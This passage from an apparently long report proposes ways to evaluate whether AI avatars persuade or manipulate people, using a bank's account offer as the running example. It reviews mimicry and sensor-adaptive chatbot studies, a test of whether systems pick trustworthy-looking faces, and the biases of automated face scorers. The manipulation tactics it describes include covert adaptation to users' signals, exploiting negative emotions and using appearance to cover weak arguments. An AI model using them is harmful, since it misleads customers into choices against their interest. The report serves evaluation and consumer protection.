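An avatar could also change its appearance during the conversation. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) warns of "intellimorphic" avatars, which would adjust their appearance, behaviour and tactics to make each user more receptive. They might add hints of the user's own features to their faces in real time. The paper argues that this is possible and dangerous but doesn't test whether it would work.

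The closest experiments concern mimicry. In *Digital chameleons*, Bailenson and Yee (2005) had an artificial agent present an argument to participants in virtual reality. The agent either copied the participant's head movements four seconds later or used the recorded movements of a previous participant. The copying agent was more persuasive, even though participants could not explicitly detect the mimicry. The recorded movements were a good control because both agents moved naturally, but only one followed the listener.

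Later studies found weaker effects. In *Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016), 50 people felt slightly more rapport with avatars that copied them, but did not trust them more. In a second, preregistered experiment with 40 other people, mimicry had no detectable effect on liking, rapport or trust, or on how often participants followed an avatar's advice in a maze. The way an avatar copies people may also matter. *The Reverse-Chameleon Effect* reports that people feel more positive about someone who mirrors their movements, but less positive about someone who copies them using the same side of the body, such as raising a left hand when they raise their left.

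Customers may also notice the mimicry. In Hale and Hamilton's first experiment, 11 of 36 people detected it after a one-second delay, but only 1 of 26 did after three seconds. The researchers excluded everyone who noticed, so their results apply only to undetected mimicry. Some of a bank's customers would notice, so an evaluator should analyse data from everyone and report the detection rate separately.

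A system can also adapt its words, using signals that users don't know they are giving. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people each held four spoken conversations in virtual reality with a chatbot that had no avatar and argued against their opinions. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the participant's heart rate and pupil size, and instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. Before participants knew about this, they rated the adaptive version 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all the conversations, opinions moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 adaptive conversations and 12 of 46 others.

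These results don't show that the chatbot read anyone's state correctly. The ordinary version lacked both the signals and the instructions to adjust its tone, and it asked questions in more of its replies (92% versus 68%). Perhaps people found the other version more convincing because it made more statements and asked fewer questions. A better control would keep the instructions but give the chatbot another participant's signals.

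To test an adaptive avatar, an evaluator could record its expressions while it gives one customer a scripted talk, then replay them to another customer. The words and the amount of movement would stay the same, but the smiles would no longer follow the viewer's reactions. Badly timed smiles might put people off, which would make the adaptive avatar seem more effective than it is. Comparing the results with the fixed version helps detect this.

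### Does the system look for a trustworthy face?

Testing whether an AI system would choose a persuasive face is much cheaper than testing whether the face works, which requires human participants. In DeepMind's terms, the first test measures propensity and the second measures efficacy.

In the proposed test, the system has to explain the locked account to a customer and may choose its presenter from five pictures. All five are versions of one person's face, edited to look more or less trustworthy, so the system can't base its choice on sex or ethnicity. Customers of the bank have already rated how trustworthy each picture looks, but the system sees only the pictures, in random order. Its goal is to get the customer to open the account in half of the trials, and to help the customer understand the terms in the other half. The evaluator repeats this with many people's faces and records how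 often the system picks the most trustworthy-looking version.

A system that chose at random would pick the trustworthy-looking face 20% of the time. Suppose the system being tested picks it in 30% of 200 trials when its goal is to explain and in 45% of 200 trials when its goal is to persuade. The system then has some general preference for trustworthy-looking faces, and the persuasive goal adds another 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 24).

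Most advertising agencies would choose a friendly presenter, so that choice alone is little cause for concern. The test becomes more informative if the evaluator also varies the quality of the account. A system that picks more trustworthy-looking faces for a bad account than for a good one is using appearance to make up for weak arguments. The evaluator could also check whether the system picks different faces for customers it classifies as old or confused, and whether it requests a customer's photograph when given a face-blending tool.

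The evaluator should also run the test with an explicit instruction to use appearance persuasively, much as Akbulut and colleagues did with verbal tactics. A system that never picks a persuasive face unprompted might do so expertly when an operator asks. To measure whether the system's choice works, the evaluator can randomly show new people either the face it picked or one of the other versions. The chosen face may be no more persuasive than the others, just as manipulative tactics in DeepMind's policy conversations had no detectable effect on outcomes.

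The nearest precedent is *The Face of Persuasion* (Aghazadeh and Kovashka, 2025), which asked AI models to pick the more persuasive of two advertisements that differed only in the race or gender of the person shown. With six racial groups, an unbiased judge would have picked each about 17% of the time. GPT-4o picked the White version 27% of the time, and two smaller models did so 22% and 18% of the time. On gender, GPT-4o preferred women and one of the smaller models preferred men. The models were judging other people's advertisements rather than choosing a face for themselves, but a system with these preferences would probably apply them when choosing an avatar.

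### Automated scores for faces

Instead of asking people to rate thousands of faces, an evaluator could use software that predicts the ratings. Operators can do this too. If predicted trustworthiness correlates at *ρ* with a face's true persuasive effect, picking the top-scoring face out of *K* gains

*ρ* × *E*ₖ × *σ*,

where *E*ₖ is the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard bell curve and *σ* is the standard deviation of the true effects. With a correlation of only 0.3, screening 1,000 faces would gain 0.3 × 3.24 × 1, or about 1 point. That is slightly more than the bank gained by testing twenty avatars on 4,000 customers, and it needs no customers at all. Nobody has measured this correlation, however, and it could be zero.

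Existing scorers are least reliable outside the population they were built for. The models in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces* were trained on 183 studio portraits of White people with neutral expressions. On new sets of faces, the best type of model made predictions that correlated with average human ratings at 0.55 across traits. All the test faces were White too, so the study doesn't show whether the models work for anybody else. Some predictions also depended on picture style. When the researchers changed the colours, hair or lighting, accuracy fell by 0.28 for models based on object recognition but by only 0.05 for those based on face recognition.

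The model for trustworthiness was better at predicting how feminine or criminal a face looked than how trustworthy it looked. An evaluator who used this model in the propensity test could conclude that a system prefers trustworthy-looking faces when it actually prefers feminine-looking ones.

General-purpose AI models have a similar problem. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) found that models that answer questions about pictures tend to attribute negative traits to people with darker skin and positive traits to people with lighter skin. If such a model scored the faces, a system that avoided dark-skinned presenters would seem to be choosing trustworthy faces. The scorer could also fail to detect a system that had learned which dark-skinned presenters Black customers trust most. Because these scorers predict an average opinion, their scores don't show whether a face suits a particular customer.

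Human raters should therefore score the faces in any test that supports a regulatory decision. Software can still help screen a large set, as long as the evaluator checks its scores against human ratings for each group of faces and viewers. DeepMind's work on text is an example to follow. Akbulut and colleagues compared their automated judge of manipulative tactics with 5,401 human annotations, then used it only on conversations about public policy, the subject for which they had checked it. An evaluator of faces could collect most annotations of this kind online.

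### Beliefs, money and time

An evaluator should measure how a face affects what people believe and what they do when they have something to lose, and whether those effects last. The bank could ask customers what the account pays and when they can withdraw their money, then give them €10 that they can take now or lock away for three months at the advertised rate. Some customers should receive a good offer and others one that leaves them worse off. A face that makes people accept more of the bad offers has probably harmed them, but it may have helped if they accept more of the good offers and no more of the bad ones.

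These outcomes can differ widely, as product choices and donations did in Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn's sustainability experiment. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment with 360 people that varied how a chatbot expressed its personality in words while asking for charitable donations. The effects on donations were mixed and indirect, and the researchers warn that chatbots might exploit negative emotions to get people to comply. A face could do the same by looking hurt when a customer hesitates, so an evaluator should also ask people how they feel afterwards.

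A study with a follow-up has to start with more people, because some won't return. In the sustainability experiment, only half of the participants returned after two months. If the bank needs 4,200 people per group at the follow-up and expects half to return, it has to start with 8,400 per group. It also has to check whether one face led more people to drop out than another. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn kept the same types of product at the follow-up but changed details such as the colour of the soap, so that participants couldn't repeat an answer they remembered. The bank could describe a similar account with a different name and rate.

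### Disclosure and subgroups

Most of the disclosure experiments described earlier told people that AI had generated a face or a message, but none told them that a company had chosen the face because it sold the most accounts. An evaluator could randomly give customers no notice, a notice that the presenter is AI-generated, or a notice that also explains how the bank chose it. If the presenter's effect disappears with the fuller notice, it probably depended on customers not knowing how the bank made its choice. If the effect remains, that shows the notice doesn't protect them.

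An evaluator testing an adaptive avatar should vary separately whether it adapts and whether participants are told that it does. Wei and colleagues included all four combinations, but they always told participants about the sensors halfway through the session. The adaptive avatar's advantage in rated persuasiveness then fell from 1.42 to 0.33 points, which could be due to the disclosure or to tiredness after two conversations. Telling some participants about the sensors from the start would have separated these explanations. The avatar's effect on opinions didn't detectably change, so people may dislike covert adaptation once they know about it and still be influenced.

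Averages can hide large effects on a few people, so the evaluator should also report results by age, sex, ethnicity, country and knowledge of the subject. But with 20 independent subgroups and no true effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will be statistically significant at the 5% level. The effect in the most affected subgroup is also likely to be overestimated, which is the winner's curse again. The evaluator should therefore name the important subgroups in advance and check any unexpected result on new participants.

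### Consent and debriefing

Participants who know that a study is about trustworthy-looking faces may start to resist their influence. Evaluators can therefore ask for consent to a study in which a presenter's appearance varies and may depend on the participant's answers or expressions, then explain the purpose afterwards. They should ask separately for permission to use a photograph or a camera, because some people will agree to a survey but not to having their face blended with another.

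Wei and colleagues had ethics approval to conceal what the chatbot received during the first two conversations. They kept to everyday topics, let people stop at any time and explained everything at the end. DeepMind's debriefing included a video and a quiz that participants had to complete, which is better than a page of text that people can skip.

Follow-ups make debriefing harder. If the bank reveals the purpose immediately, it may remove the lasting effect it wants to measure. If it waits two months, participants might act on bad advice in the meantime. The evaluator could delay the explanation only when the claims are true or the product is invented, and correct on the same day anything that could lead to a real loss.

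### What result should count as a concern?

There is no agreed threshold, and the European ban applies only to significant harm, which no ethical experiment could cause. Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller effects, partly because minor harm to each person can add up to serious harm to a society.

Limiting only the persuasive effect would be a poor rule, because the same effect can lead people into a good account or a bad one. Suppose the bank's chosen avatar is truly 0.9 points better than average and each point persuades another 0.2% of customers to open an account. With 5 million customers, the bank gains 9,000 accounts. If a third of these customers later need their money early and pay a €60 penalty, the avatar has cost them €180,000. That is not a catastrophe, but a consumer regulator might still object.

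The regulator could set a maximum effect for each product, with lower limits for products that can do more harm, and require the bank to show that its chosen avatar's effect is below the limit. The upper end of the confidence interval should have to fall below the limit. If the bank only had to report no significant effect, it could pass by running a study too small to detect one. With 200 people per group, the confidence interval around an estimate of zero would still extend to 2.9 points, even after adjusting for earlier ratings.

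Some results should prompt a closer look whatever the size of the average effect. These include a face that makes people accept bad offers more often, an effect concentrated among the people who understand the product least, and a system that picks more trustworthy-looking faces for worse products.

### The case for testing words instead

There is a good case for spending evaluators' limited money on testing what a system says rather than how it looks. Typed conversations with AI moved opinions by about 10 percentage points in the British experiments, and no study has found an effect that large from editing a realistic speaker's face. False or dangerous claims are also harmful in any modality, and transcripts are much cheaper to test than faces.

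This is a strong argument for testing words first, particularly for models that output only text. It is weaker for a company that sells avatars or tests them on its customers, because the company already has participants and a transcript can't show what its search has found. Results for appearance may also last longer than those for words, since developers replace their language models every few months but can keep the same avatar. An evaluator would still need to check occasionally that the avatar has the same effect with a more persuasive model.

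The two kinds of test can sometimes share participants. An evaluator already running a trial of 10,000 people with a talking avatar can randomly show half of them one face and half another. This hardly affects the precision of the results about words, and it lets the evaluator measure the difference between the faces to within about 1 point on a 100-point scale, or 0.6 points after adjusting for earlier ratings. The main extra work is generating the second face.
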